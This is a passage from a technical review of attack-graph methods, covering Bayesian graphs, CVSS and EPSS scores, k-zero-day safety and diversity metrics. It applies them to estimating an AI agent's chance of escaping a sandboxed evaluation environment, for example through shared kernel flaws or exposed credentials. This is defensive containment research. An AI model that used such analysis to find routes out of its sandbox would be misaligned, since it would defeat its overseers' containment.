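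Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cycle. In the first, every step into the cycle requires something the attacker can only get inside it, so the attacker can never enter and every node in the cycle has a probability of zero. The second kind has one entrance, and the arrow leading back to it can be deleted without removing a real attack path. The third kind is difficult because it has several entrances, and deleting any arrow would remove a real attack path.

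The solution is to calculate each node's probability on a temporary copy of the graph, after removing every arrow that leaves the node and anything the attacker can then no longer reach. Removing these parts doesn't change the node's probability, because nothing an attacker does after reaching a node can affect whether he reached it. However, the method still treats paths that share a step as independent.

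Homer and colleagues handle both problems together. They trace every path that goes through the cycle without visiting any node twice, then use the method for shared steps to combine them. The number of these paths can also grow exponentially.

In *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020), Matthews, Mace and colleagues present an algorithm that leaves the graph intact and stops following any cycle it reaches during the calculation. They ran it on artificial graphs of up to 15,000 nodes, equivalent to at least 750 machines with five flaws each.

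### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node has a table giving its probability for each combination of states of the nodes that lead into it. A Bayesian attack graph is an attack graph with such tables. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) credits Liu and Man with the first one, in 2005.

The tables can represent more than AND and OR. Frigault and Wang (2008) proposed them because earlier methods could not handle cases where exploiting one flaw makes another easier to exploit. For example, a table could set the probability of exploiting the second flaw at 0.1 for an attacker who has not exploited the first and 0.5 for one who has.

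A Bayesian network can also take in new evidence. If an alarm shows that an attacker has reached one machine, the administrator sets that node's probability to 1 and recalculates the others. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012) used this method in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* to assess attacks in progress and choose defences. They let the administrator set a probability at the starting node to represent the attacker's ability or intentions.

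In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) recommend setting the starting node, which represents the presence of an attacker, to 1 rather than a lower value such as 0.7. They show that with 0.7 in Wang and colleagues' example network, evidence that the attacker has advanced through the file server also raises the probability of the direct route to the database server. The arithmetic is correct, because the evidence confirms that there is an attacker, but they consider the result misleading because nothing suggests that he took the direct route.

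The main disadvantage is the amount of computing required. A full table of every combination of states for a 40-node graph would take up 8,192 gigabytes. Calculating the probabilities is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every graph. Poolsappasit and colleagues use a fast method, but Muñoz-González and colleagues say it is valid only for a graph that forms a single chain.

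Muñoz-González and colleagues use the junction tree algorithm, which groups related nodes into clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree and passes results between them. On random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two arrows into each, it took less than a second on average, compared with almost 1,000 seconds for Liu and Man's earlier method, which repeats the calculation for every node. The computation it needs still rises exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, so a small, densely connected graph can take more computation than a large one made of loosely connected parts.

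Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain cycles. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) criticises several earlier papers, including Frigault and Wang's, for not explaining how they handle cycles. Its own model unrolls each cycle into separate paths, which keeps every possible attack but makes the graph larger.

These demands are unlikely to be a serious obstacle for an evaluation environment of a few dozen machines. Dependence that does not appear in the graph is a bigger problem.

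### Barriers that fail together

If an agent has to pass two barriers to escape, the exact rule for its chance of passing both is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first).

With a chance of 0.1 at each barrier, the answer is 0.01 if they are independent and 0.1 if the same cause defeats both. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If both barriers have the same probability p, the formula is

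P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between passing one and passing the other. With p = 0.1, a correlation of only 0.1 almost doubles the result, from 0.01 to 0.019, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.055. The possible error also grows with the number of barriers. Three independent barriers give 0.001, but a cause that defeats all three still gives 0.1, so an evaluator who assumes independence could underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

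Dependence can also lower the risk. If an attempt on the first barrier sets off an alarm and the defenders then close the second, the chance of passing both may be less than 0.01.

**Shared software** is the common cause that Homer and colleagues discuss most. Suppose an attacker must exploit the same flaw on two machines, and has a 0.6 chance of succeeding on the first. The usual calculation gives the probability of exploiting both as 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But someone who has just exploited a flaw will almost certainly be able to do it again, so the probability is really close to 0.6. The same applies to two containers on one computer, because a single flaw in their shared kernel may defeat both.

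If the shared flaw gives the attacker alternative routes, assuming independence makes the estimate too high. In Wang and colleagues' example, every path to root on the database server involves the file-transfer flaw, a remote login and the final flaw. If an attacker can exploit a given type of flaw either everywhere or nowhere, his chance of reaching root is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072, instead of the 0.087 calculated by assuming independence.

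**Shared credentials** have a similar effect. If the same password opens two machines, an attacker who steals it has passed both barriers. Under MulVAL's rules, an attacker with root on a machine also gets its users' passwords. The graph can therefore show the connection if the facts list those users' accounts on other machines, and the method for shared steps will then handle it correctly. The graph will leave out any password that someone has reused without telling the administrator.

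**The attacker's skill** can make success at one step correlated with success at another, even when the steps have no software or password in common. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who passes each of two barriers with a probability of 0.82, and the others pass each with a probability of 0.02. The average for each barrier is then 0.1. Even if the barriers are independent for any particular attacker, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes both is 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², or about 0.068. That is nearly seven times the 0.01 that comes from multiplying the averages. An evaluator who does not know how capable a new AI agent is faces the same problem, because success at the first barrier is evidence that the agent can pass the second.

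Homer and colleagues encountered hidden dependence when they tested their method on a department's computers at Kansas State University. One server had 67 known flaws, 62 of them in the Firefox browser, and another had only four. Their method gave an attacker a 0.99 chance of taking over the first server and a 0.89 chance of taking over the second, a surprisingly small difference. The system administrator pointed out that ten flaws in one program are less dangerous than ten flaws in ten programs, because an attacker who doesn't know how to attack a program gains little from extra flaws in it.

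They therefore grouped the flaws in each program under an extra node representing the attacker's ability to exploit that program, so that either every flaw in the group works for him or none does. The results changed to 0.98 and 0.73, a difference closer to what experienced administrators expected. The correction is crude because it treats flaws in the same program as completely dependent and flaws in different programs as independent.

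The administrator still did not accept that the servers were at high risk. Most of the flaws were in programs that people rarely opened on a server. Homer and colleagues had used a fixed probability of 0.8 that someone would open them, and correcting for dependence does not fix an unrealistic step probability.

Bayesian attack graphs can represent all these common causes, but only if someone adds them. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that exploiting a flaw on one machine does not change the chance of exploiting it on another, and that all attackers have the same skill. They say such assumptions are common in attack graph research.

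### What the number means

In the NIST example, the attacker's chance of controlling the database server is 0.47. Researchers disagree about what such a number refers to.

Wang and colleagues interpret the probability computed from an attack graph as the fraction of attackers who succeed, out of all those who try to compromise the network in a given period. They offer this interpretation in response to the criticism that probabilities are too abstract to measure security. Under this interpretation, the probability assigned to each step has to cover both whether an attacker can exploit a flaw and whether he will choose to. For example, a flaw that is easy to exploit but that few attackers notice gets a low probability.

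Interpreting the probability as a frequency makes sense for a company that faces thousands of attackers. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the fraction of repeated runs in which the agent escapes, which evaluators can try to measure. But that fraction does not separate the agent's ability to escape from its inclination to try.

Homer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a dedicated attacker who tries every path in the graph, so their result is the probability that at least one path works. They include a separate probability that anyone attacks at all but set it to 1. A cautious evaluator would do the same for an AI agent.

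Singhal and Ou call their result the "absolute probability" of a successful attack, but they don't specify how long the attacker has or how much effort he makes. Homer and colleagues point out that the longer an attack continues, the more likely some employee is to click on a malicious link.

The number can also be read as a degree of belief. The 0.8 for visiting a malicious website comes from an administrator's judgment, not a count of visits, so the 0.47 is how strongly someone who accepts that judgment and the other inputs should expect an attack to succeed. Two administrators can therefore get different answers for the same network without either miscalculating. This reading also fits how Bayesian networks revise probabilities after new evidence. However, the result may look much more precise than the opinions behind it.

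Homer and colleagues concede that accurate step probabilities are "virtually impossible to obtain", but they argue that a sound calculation is still useful. If the method is correct, a strange result must come from a bad input or an unrealistic assumption, and the user can look for it. Their experience at Kansas State illustrates this.

The most modest reading is that the number is only a score for comparing configurations. Singhal and Ou mainly use it this way, to show how much each change would protect the database server. A comparison can be right even if all the numbers are too high or too low, as long as the errors are similar across configurations.

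But an error can affect some options more than others. In the NIST example, fixing the workstations leaves the database server with a 0.12 probability of compromise, and fixing the web server leaves it with 0.43. Suppose the web server's flaw is easier to exploit than Singhal and Ou assumed, with a step probability of 0.9 instead of 0.2. Fixing the workstations then leaves 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while fixing the web server still leaves 0.43, so the ranking reverses. Before relying on a comparison, an evaluator can vary the doubtful inputs and check whether the same option still ranks first. A stable ranking is enough to choose between two sandbox designs, but deciding whether the better one is safe enough for a particular agent requires an absolute probability.

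## Why CVSS scores do not give probabilities

Every step in an attack graph needs a probability, but few people have time to measure one for each flaw in a network, so many researchers start from the flaw's CVSS score, which they can look up in a public database. These scores help administrators decide which flaws to fix first, but they work badly as probabilities.

### What goes into a score

Version 2 of CVSS, from 2007, is the one behind the NIST example. Its base score combines six ratings. Three describe the attack: where the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC) and how often he must log in (Au). The other three describe the harm to the system's confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each rating stands for a fixed number, and for any flaw that does some harm the score is:

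- Impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
- Exploitability = 20 × AV × AC × Au
- Base score = (0.6 × Impact + 0.4 × Exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176

Singhal and Ou calculate the CVSS score of a flaw in an antivirus program from the values CVSS assigns to its features. The attacker must already be logged in to the machine (0.395) and must wait for special conditions (0.35), but doesn't need to log in again (0.704). A successful attack causes a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (0.66 each). These values give an impact score of 10.0, an exploitability score of 1.9 and a base score of 6.2.

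Later versions changed the ratings:

| | Version 2 (2007) | Version 3 (2015) | Version 4.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | Low, medium or high | Low or high | Two separate ratings |
| Harm beyond the flawed component | Not rated | "Scope": changed or unchanged | Separate harm ratings for other systems |
| Optional adjustments | Temporal, environmental | Temporal, environmental | Threat, environmental |
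| Highest severity band | High (7.0–10.0) | Critical (9.0–10.0) | Critical (9.0–10.0) |

Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* describes how version 4.0 split one difficulty rating into two. One covers the defences an attacker must get past, and the other covers conditions that must hold on the target. Version 4.0 also has supplemental ratings, including whether an attacker can automate the attack. That rating is relevant to assessing an AI agent, but supplemental ratings never change the score under the official specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

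According to FIRST, the base score measures severity. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to attack and on what the flawed system protects. FIRST added a warning to version 3.1 that CVSS "should not be used alone to assess risk" (The Hacker News, *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023). According to Rapid7 (2023), a version 4.0 score comes much closer to risk once the user fills in the threat and environmental ratings. If the user leaves them blank, the formula uses the worst case for both.

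Most users get their scores from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that the NVD supplies only base ratings and that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". It also explains that when a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD analysts assume the worst and score it 10.0.

### From a score to a probability

The usual way to convert a CVSS score to a probability is to divide it by its maximum. The simplest version divides the whole base score by 10. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) divides only the exploitability part by its maximum. Singhal and Ou use only the complexity rating, and convert high complexity to 0.2, medium to 0.6 and low to 0.9.

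These methods can give very different answers for the same flaw:

| Flaw | Base score ÷ 10 | Exploitability ÷ 10 | Complexity rating only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus program | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Web server in the NIST example | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.2 |

In the first version of the NIST example, the attacker had a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of controlling the database server. Using CVSS base scores divided by 10 as the probabilities would make that chance 0.76 × 0.85 = 0.65.

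The base score is the worst choice because it includes harm. If the web server's flaw did only partial harm, its score would fall from 7.6 to 5.1, and an attack graph would show it as harder to exploit even though the attack would be just as difficult.

The exploitability part of the score leaves out harm, but it is lower for flaws that require the attacker to be on the machine already. The two flaws in the table have the same ratings except that the web server's flaw works over a network and the antivirus flaw requires the attacker to be on the machine. This difference alone lowers exploitability from 4.9 to 1.9. The attack graph already accounts for whether the attacker is on the machine, so using exploitability divided by 10 as a probability counts the same obstacle twice. This is a serious error for a sandboxed agent, which starts on the machine, because the method gives lower probabilities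 to the flaws the agent is best placed to use.

Cheng and colleagues (2012) addressed this kind of problem in *Aggregating CVSS Base Scores for Semantics-Rich Network Security Metrics* by going back to the underlying ratings, where it is clearer how one flaw affects another. For example, if exploiting one flaw gives the attacker an account that the next flaw requires, the login requirement is no longer an obstacle. Singhal and Ou's use of complexity alone is a cruder way to avoid double counting. Neither method provides a basis for assigning high complexity a probability of 0.2. CVSS itself uses 0.35 for that rating and doesn't treat that number as a probability.

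### Numbers that only rank

A flaw with a score of 8 is more severe than one with a score of 4, but the scores don't imply that an attack on it is twice as likely to succeed. The constants in the formulas are also open to question. Spring and colleagues (2018) objected that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified" (reported in Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*).

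The exact numbers matter little for ranking flaws, which depends only on their order. An attack graph multiplies the numbers, so their sizes matter. Suppose Singhal and Ou had chosen 0.02, 0.06 and 0.09 for the three levels of complexity. The order would be the same, but the chance of reaching the database server would drop from 0.12 to 0.0012. Errors also compound on longer paths. If every step probability is twice what it should be, the result for a five-step path is 32 times too high.

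FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on another scoring system, EPSS, warns users against combining the CVSS scores of several vulnerabilities, but the purpose of putting those scores on an attack graph is to combine them.

Herttuainen and colleagues also combine these probabilities by treating all the flaws in one program as alternative ways in. Ten flaws with a probability of 0.5 each give a combined probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999. The result approaches 1 as flaws are added, and one device in their study has 170 known flaws. Homer and colleagues ran into the same problem with browser flaws at Kansas State University.

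### Disagreement between raters

The people who assign CVSS ratings often disagree. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years, though few had taken FIRST's training course. Each participant rated four flaws under version 3.1. The flaws were of common types, but the researchers focused on ratings that experts had already called difficult, so people probably disagree less about typical ratings.

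About 60% of participants correctly classified a flaw in a document reader as local, while 40% classified it as a network flaw. For a browser flaw, about 70% correctly chose network and 30% chose local. Mistakes like these can change an attack graph's structure as well as its numbers, because MulVAL treats local and remote flaws differently.

The results were worse for scope, which records whether a flaw in one component can affect others outside its security boundary. Evaluators need this information about a sandbox. About 60% of participants chose "unchanged" for each of five flaws, whether that was correct or not. Their agreement was below 0.1 every time, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". Version 4.0 dropped the scope rating, but raters must still judge the harm to other systems.

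Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. Of these participants, 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Some of these flaws may have been near the edge of a band, so a small change in the score could have moved them.

Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. Consulting the documents more often might therefore reduce the disagreement, at least where they give a clear answer.

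### Scores and real attacks

If CVSS scores worked as probabilities, attackers would exploit high-scoring flaws much more often than low-scoring ones. Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested this in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* and found that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. A published, working demonstration of an attack was a much better guide.

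More recent figures also show a large gap between severity and exploitation. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, more than half of all published flaws have a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws each month, or around 4% of those now in the catalogue.

This evidence is less damaging to attack graphs than it looks, because a step probability assumes that the attacker is already trying that step. Attackers prefer flaws in popular software and ignore many others that would be easy to exploit, so CVSS could predict their choices badly and still describe the difficulty of an attack fairly well. Testing this would require records of failed attempts, which attackers don't publish, as well as successful ones.

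### Ranking fixes with crude scores

The best defence of using CVSS in attack graphs is that an administrator may only need to know what to fix first. Three quarters of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' study considered CVSS useful, even though most knew that scores differ between raters. If the layout of the network matters more than the exact numbers, a rough score may be good enough for this purpose.

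A study by Herttuainen and colleagues gives this argument some support. They modelled the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut off up to 225,000 customers for about three hours. For each of 11 devices, they calculated an expected impact, which combines the chance of an attack reaching the device with the harm it would do there. They did this once with CVSS version 2 scores and once with scores from IronMiner, a Lockheed Martin system that uses machine learning and reports of real attacks to score flaws from 1 to 10.

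| Device | Expected impact with CVSS | Expected impact with IronMiner |
|---|---|---|
| Database server | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| First control interface (iFIX) | 23.2 | 25.6 |
| Second control interface (Simatic) | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Industrial controller | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Engineering workstation | 9.5 | 20.9 |
| Network switch | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Substation control | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Protective relay | 0.0 | 1.3 |

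The other three devices had impacts between 3 and 9 under both systems. The two rankings of all 11 devices have a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. The scores agree closely on devices near the attacker's entry point and differ more at the far end of the network. The switch's expected impact is eight times as high with IronMiner.

Much of the agreement comes from what the two calculations share. Herttuainen and colleagues attribute the high values to the devices' closeness to the entry point, their many flaws and the number of attack steps within the database server, none of which depends on the scoring system. Both calculations also take their harm ratings from CVSS, because IronMiner doesn't estimate harm. The agreement is decent evidence that this network's ranking is not very sensitive to the choice of score, but it doesn't show that either score is accurate.

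Herttuainen and colleagues also conclude that their methods found the same kinds of attack as those in the incident record. This match is weaker evidence than it seems. The public report on the attack did not disclose how the power company's network was set up, so they built a simplified version from that report and their own assumptions. In Lockheed Martin's part of the study, AI agents learned to attack this network through trial and error. The researchers gave the agents the real attackers' objective and restricted them to techniques associated with that group, which made a similar result more likely.

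The agents' most likely attack also depends on a flaw whose CVE number dates from 2016, the year after the real attack. It uses that flaw three times in a row, with a probability of 0.77 each time, so the combined probability is 0.77³ = 0.46. If someone who has exploited the flaw once can do it again, the combined probability should be close to 0.77.

### EPSS and the lists of exploited flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) does produce a probability, which Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* defines as the chance that someone will observe exploitation activity against a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates the scores every day. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks, reported in April 2026 that the model used about 1,400 signals, including exploit databases and attack reports.

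Empirical Security released the current version, EPSS 5, in June 2026. It covers more than 318,000 CVEs. It scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. A model can rank flaws well and still give inaccurate probabilities. For the probabilities to be accurate, about 10% of the flaws scored at 10% must be exploited, and likewise for every other score. Empirical Security reports that version 5 is also more accurate in this sense but gives no figure.

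The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a simpler record, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists only flaws that attackers have already exploited (Bissett, 2026, *EOL Risk Score vs EPSS vs CISA KEV*). A flaw is either on the list or not, so the list gives no probability.

*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST paper, proposes a metric that falls between the two. The metric combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that someone has already exploited it. For example, if the score was 5% in each of 12 successive 30-day periods, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. This calculation assumes that the periods are independent. If attackers have ignored the flaw for a lasting reason, such as the rarity of the software, the true figure will be lower.

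### Someone, somewhere

All three alternatives concern exploitation by anyone, anywhere. An evaluator needs the chance that one agent succeeds against one target if it tries. The two can differ enormously. Suppose each attempt to exploit a flaw has a 0.1% chance of success and attackers make 10,000 independent attempts in a month. At least one attempt will almost certainly succeed, but an agent that tries once has only a 0.1% chance.

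EPSS is further from what the evaluator needs because it predicts observed activity, which can include failed attempts. It therefore depends heavily on how many attackers are interested in a flaw, which is irrelevant once the evaluator assumes that the agent will try to exploit it.

A low EPSS score can be just as misleading. *Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026) describes a flaw in Juniper network equipment that scored only 1.7% even though it was already in CISA's catalogue. Attackers had used it only in a few targeted attacks, which the sensors that detect mass scanning tend to miss. Exploiting the flaw requires local access, which an agent in a sandbox may already have.

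EPSS is also trained on the activity of past attackers, most of whom had to decide whether a flaw was worth their time. An agent whose runs cost about a dollar can try flaws that they ignored. EPSS scores may change as more attackers use AI, but only after someone has observed the attacks. A known exploit is still useful evidence, since it proves that an attack can work and may give the agent something to copy. But an evaluator has to test the agent itself to learn how often it will succeed.

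### Fewer scores from the NVD

The supply of CVSS scores has also become less reliable. In April 2026, NIST announced that the NVD would stop trying to analyse every CVE (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. NIST's analysts added details to almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year, but their backlog kept growing.

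The NVD now prioritises flaws that are in CISA's catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, or in software that the government classes as critical (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't automatically add severity scores or lists of affected products. It has also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the submitting organisation has already scored. Users therefore often have only one organisation's score for a flaw, and it may come from the company that made the software.

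*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CVE disclosures for the year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Even at its record pace, NIST could have analysed fewer than half of them. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) describes a consultation, which closed in October, on adding more automation and AI to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

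Missing details about a flaw can harm an attack graph more than a missing score. An evaluator can guess a probability, but a program like MulVAL requires data on which product has the flaw and what an attacker gains from it, and without that data the graph may omit the whole step. Older conversion methods have a further problem with newer flaws, because the NVD stopped producing version 2 scores in July 2022. Singhal and Ou's method uses three levels of complexity, but version 3 has only low and high.

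Some public flaws have a CVE number but no record in the official list. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 of them on 5 October 2026, so any tool that relies on the list would miss them.

### Weaknesses that never get a score

Many weaknesses, such as misconfigurations and exposed passwords, will never have a CVE. The attack on Ukraine's grid relied heavily on such weaknesses. Herttuainen and colleagues take a sequence of events from the incident report that includes deceptive emails, access to stored account credentials and a badly configured firewall. CVSS scores and EPSS estimates are for individual software flaws, so there are none for these steps.

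Extending CVSS to such weaknesses doesn't work well either. Wunder and colleagues included two security deficiencies in their survey, a missing protective setting and a server that reveals its software version. Neither is enough for an attack by itself. Some participants said the correct score was zero, while others gave much higher scores. One deliberately chose false ratings to get a score that felt right. When 27 participants rated the missing setting again nine months later, 15 put it in a different severity band.

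Singhal and Ou leave such numbers to the administrator's judgment. An evaluator would have to make a similar judgment about how likely an agent is to exploit an access key in a readable file or a firewall rule that is too permissive. Leaving that step out of the graph because it has no CVSS score gives it a probability of zero.

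## Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

CVSS and EPSS scores exist only for known flaws. A defender who has fixed all of those still has to worry about zero-days, which nobody can list or score in advance. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) leaves zero-days out of its graphs because, although they would be easy to add, it would be hard to estimate a reasonable probability for them.

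*k-Zero Day Safety*, a 2010 paper by Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, avoids the problem by counting the smallest number of different zero-days an attacker would need to reach a target, without having to know what those flaws are. This number is k. Wang and colleagues extended the work in 2014.

Counting the unknown flaws (zero-days) an attacker would need requires no facts about any particular flaw. This avoids the objection that zero-days can't be measured because software flaws are harder to predict than hardware faults and the process of finding them seems chaotic. Existing scores don't help, because they rate how hard it is to exploit a known flaw, not how hard it is to find a new one.

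### How to count them

The 2010 paper builds the count in stages:

1. List the machines, the services that other machines can reach over the network, the connections between machines and the levels of privilege on each machine. Firewalls count as machines. The list includes connections that a firewall currently blocks, because a flaw in the firewall could reopen them.
2. Assume that every one of these services has a zero-day, and every firewall too. To exploit it, an attacker needs a connection to the service and some privilege on the machine he attacks from.
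3. Assume another zero-day at each privilege boundary, such as the one between an ordinary user and root.
4. Add the known flaws, which cost the attacker nothing. Misconfigured programs and trust between machines also count as free shortcuts.
5. Decide which zero-days to count only once. Two attacks on the same program on different machines use one flaw. A service and a privilege boundary also count once between them if nothing isolates the service, so that taking it over gives the higher privilege directly.
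6. Count the distinct zero-days in every attack sequence that reaches the target. The smallest count is k.

In symbols, for a target a,

k(a) = min D(q), taken over all attack sequences q that reach a,

where D(q) is the largest number of zero-day exploits in q that are all distinct from one another. If k is 0, known flaws are enough. If k is 2, the target can withstand any single zero-day, but some pair would defeat it.

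An evaluator cannot simply add zero-days to a finished attack graph, because the program that built the graph may have discarded known flaws that no attacker could reach, and a zero-day can make them reachable.

Wang and colleagues include privilege boundaries to represent isolation such as sandboxes and virtual machines. They leave out individual programs that an attacker can only exploit from inside a machine, because there are too many and he may install his own. All the flaws in a container's shared kernel would therefore appear as a single assumed flaw at the boundary. This works for counting the flaws an agent needs, since one is enough, but the count is the same whether the kernel has one flaw or a hundred.

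For a network with several targets, the overall k is the average of the targets' k values, weighted by how valuable each target is. This average can hide a weak point. If two equally valuable targets have k values of 1 and 5, the average is 3, but containment depends on the lowest k, because an agent needs only one way out.

### An example

The papers' main example has a web server, an internal server and a firewall that stops outsiders from connecting to the internal server. The web server runs a web service and a remote-login service. The internal server runs only the same remote-login service. The attacker is outside and wants root access on the internal server. None of the software has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph shows no attack.

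Wang and colleagues compare two sets of rules for the web server. The default rules let anyone use its remote-login service. The stricter rules let only certain addresses use it, so an outsider would first have to defeat the program that enforces this restriction.

| Route to the internal server | Zero-days needed, default rules | Zero-days needed, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Web service, then remote login on the internal server | 2 | 2 |
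| Remote login on the web server, then on the internal server | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then remote login on the internal server | 2 | 2 |
| **k** | **1** | **2** |

Under the default rules, an attacker can get into both machines through a single flaw in the remote-login program. The stricter rules raise k to 2, but an administrator who considered only known flaws would see no reason to adopt them.

Using a different remote-login program on one of the machines would also have raised k from 1 to 2. Once the stricter rules are in place, this change no longer raises k, because every route already needs the remote-login flaw and one other. Isolating the internal server's remote-login service does raise k to 3, if taking over that service no longer gives the attacker root.

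The 2014 paper applies the same count to several larger networks, where the effect of a change is harder to guess:

| Change | k before | k after |
|---|---|---|
| Run different software on three web servers that all lead to the target | 2 | 2 |
| Leave an unnecessary service running, with a known flaw in it | 4 | 3 |
| Add a backup server next to the original | 2 | 2 |
| Add a backup server in a weaker part of the network, with a direct link to the original | 2 | 1 |
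| Add a backup server deeper in the network | 2 | 3 |
| Move a machine behind a different firewall | 3 | 2 |

An attacker could get close to the badly placed backup through known flaws, and the backup ran the same file-sharing service as the original, so one zero-day was enough to take over both. In the last case, the move gave the machine a new connection that the attacker could use. The paper gives the original count for that case as two, but the attacks it lists need three, which also fits its statement that k falls by one.

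### How hard k is to compute

Finding the exact value of k, the number of unknown flaws an attacker would need, is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method for finding k could also be used to find the attack with the fewest steps, a problem already known to be hard. Their exact algorithm works backwards from the target and lists every minimal combination of exploits that reaches it. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

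Checking whether k exceeds a small fixed number is much easier than computing k exactly. To show that k is at least 3, a program only has to rule out every attack that uses one or two distinct zero-days. Ou's test of every pair of invented flaws in MulVAL checks nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues' version searches forward from the attacker's starting point and abandons a path once it has used too many distinct flaws.

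The paper describes the running time as polynomial when the limit on k is fixed, but the exponent in its formula is the length of the longest attack that stays under the limit. An attacker can reuse one flaw on many machines without raising k, so the search could still be slow in a network where every machine runs the same software.

For some networks, a fast method can also solve the problem exactly by finding the shortest route through a graph. It works if each attack needs only one foothold on another machine and related flaws occur only on the same or neighbouring machines. The second condition is hard to meet because organisations often install the same remote-login program everywhere.

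All these methods need a complete attack graph, which may be too large to build. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) build only the parts they need, in up to three stages.

The first stage checks whether k reaches a chosen minimum. The program extends the graph one layer at a time from the attacker's starting point and drops any path that already needs that many zero-days. If no remaining path reaches the target, the network passes.

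The second stage looks for an upper limit on k. At each node, the program keeps only the few partial attacks that need the fewest zero-days, and it follows the most promising ones first. Any complete attack it finds is valid in the model, so k cannot be higher than the number of zero-days that attack needs. The true k may be lower, because the program may have discarded the beginning of an attack that needs fewer. In the example with the default rules, this method can return 2 when the true k is 1.

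If the upper limit is low enough, the third stage computes k exactly. It reuses the partial graph and ignores any path that exceeds the limit.

Albanese and colleagues report that the first stage took about 20 seconds to determine that k was greater than 3 on a graph of 80,000 nodes. The second stage took under 20 seconds on almost 90,000 nodes, though keeping more partial attacks at each node made it considerably slower. In most cases both stages generated less than half of the full graph. They did not time the third stage separately.

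When the program kept only one partial attack at each node, the upper limit was about 1.4 times the true k, and the error shrank as the program kept more. Measuring the error required computing the true k by brute force, so these tests used graphs of only 7 to 341 nodes. The results were more accurate on the larger graphs, but nobody has shown that this continues up to 80,000 nodes. Overestimating k makes a network look safer than it is, so an evaluator should rely on the first stage, which cannot overstate k within the model.

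### Network diversity

In the example, k was only 1 under the default rules because two machines ran the same program. *Network Diversity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposes three measures of how well a network's mix of products stops one flaw from letting an attacker through several barriers.

The first measure, d₁, comes from ecology. Biologists count the species in an ecosystem but give less credit to a mix in which one species dominates. For a network, the effective number of products is

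r = 1 / (p₁^p₁ × p₂^p₂ × … × pₘ^pₘ),

where each p is one product's share of all the installed copies, and d₁ is r divided by the number of copies. Two products with two copies each have an effective number of 2 and a d₁ of 0.5. With one copy of the first and three of the second, the effective number falls to about 1.75 and d₁ to 0.44. This measure takes no account of where the products are. Three web servers might run three different products and still all fall to an attacker who breaks into one and spreads through a shared file server.

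The second measure, d₂, follows the attack paths:

d₂ = fewest distinct products on any path ÷ fewest steps on any path.

Zhang and colleagues work through a network with six attack paths. The shortest path has three steps, and the path with the fewest different products has two, so d₂ is 2/3. The numerator is essentially k, and the denominator is the largest k could be if no two steps shared a product. A high d₂ therefore doesn't mean that a network is safe. If an attacker can reach the target in one step, d₂ is 1/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

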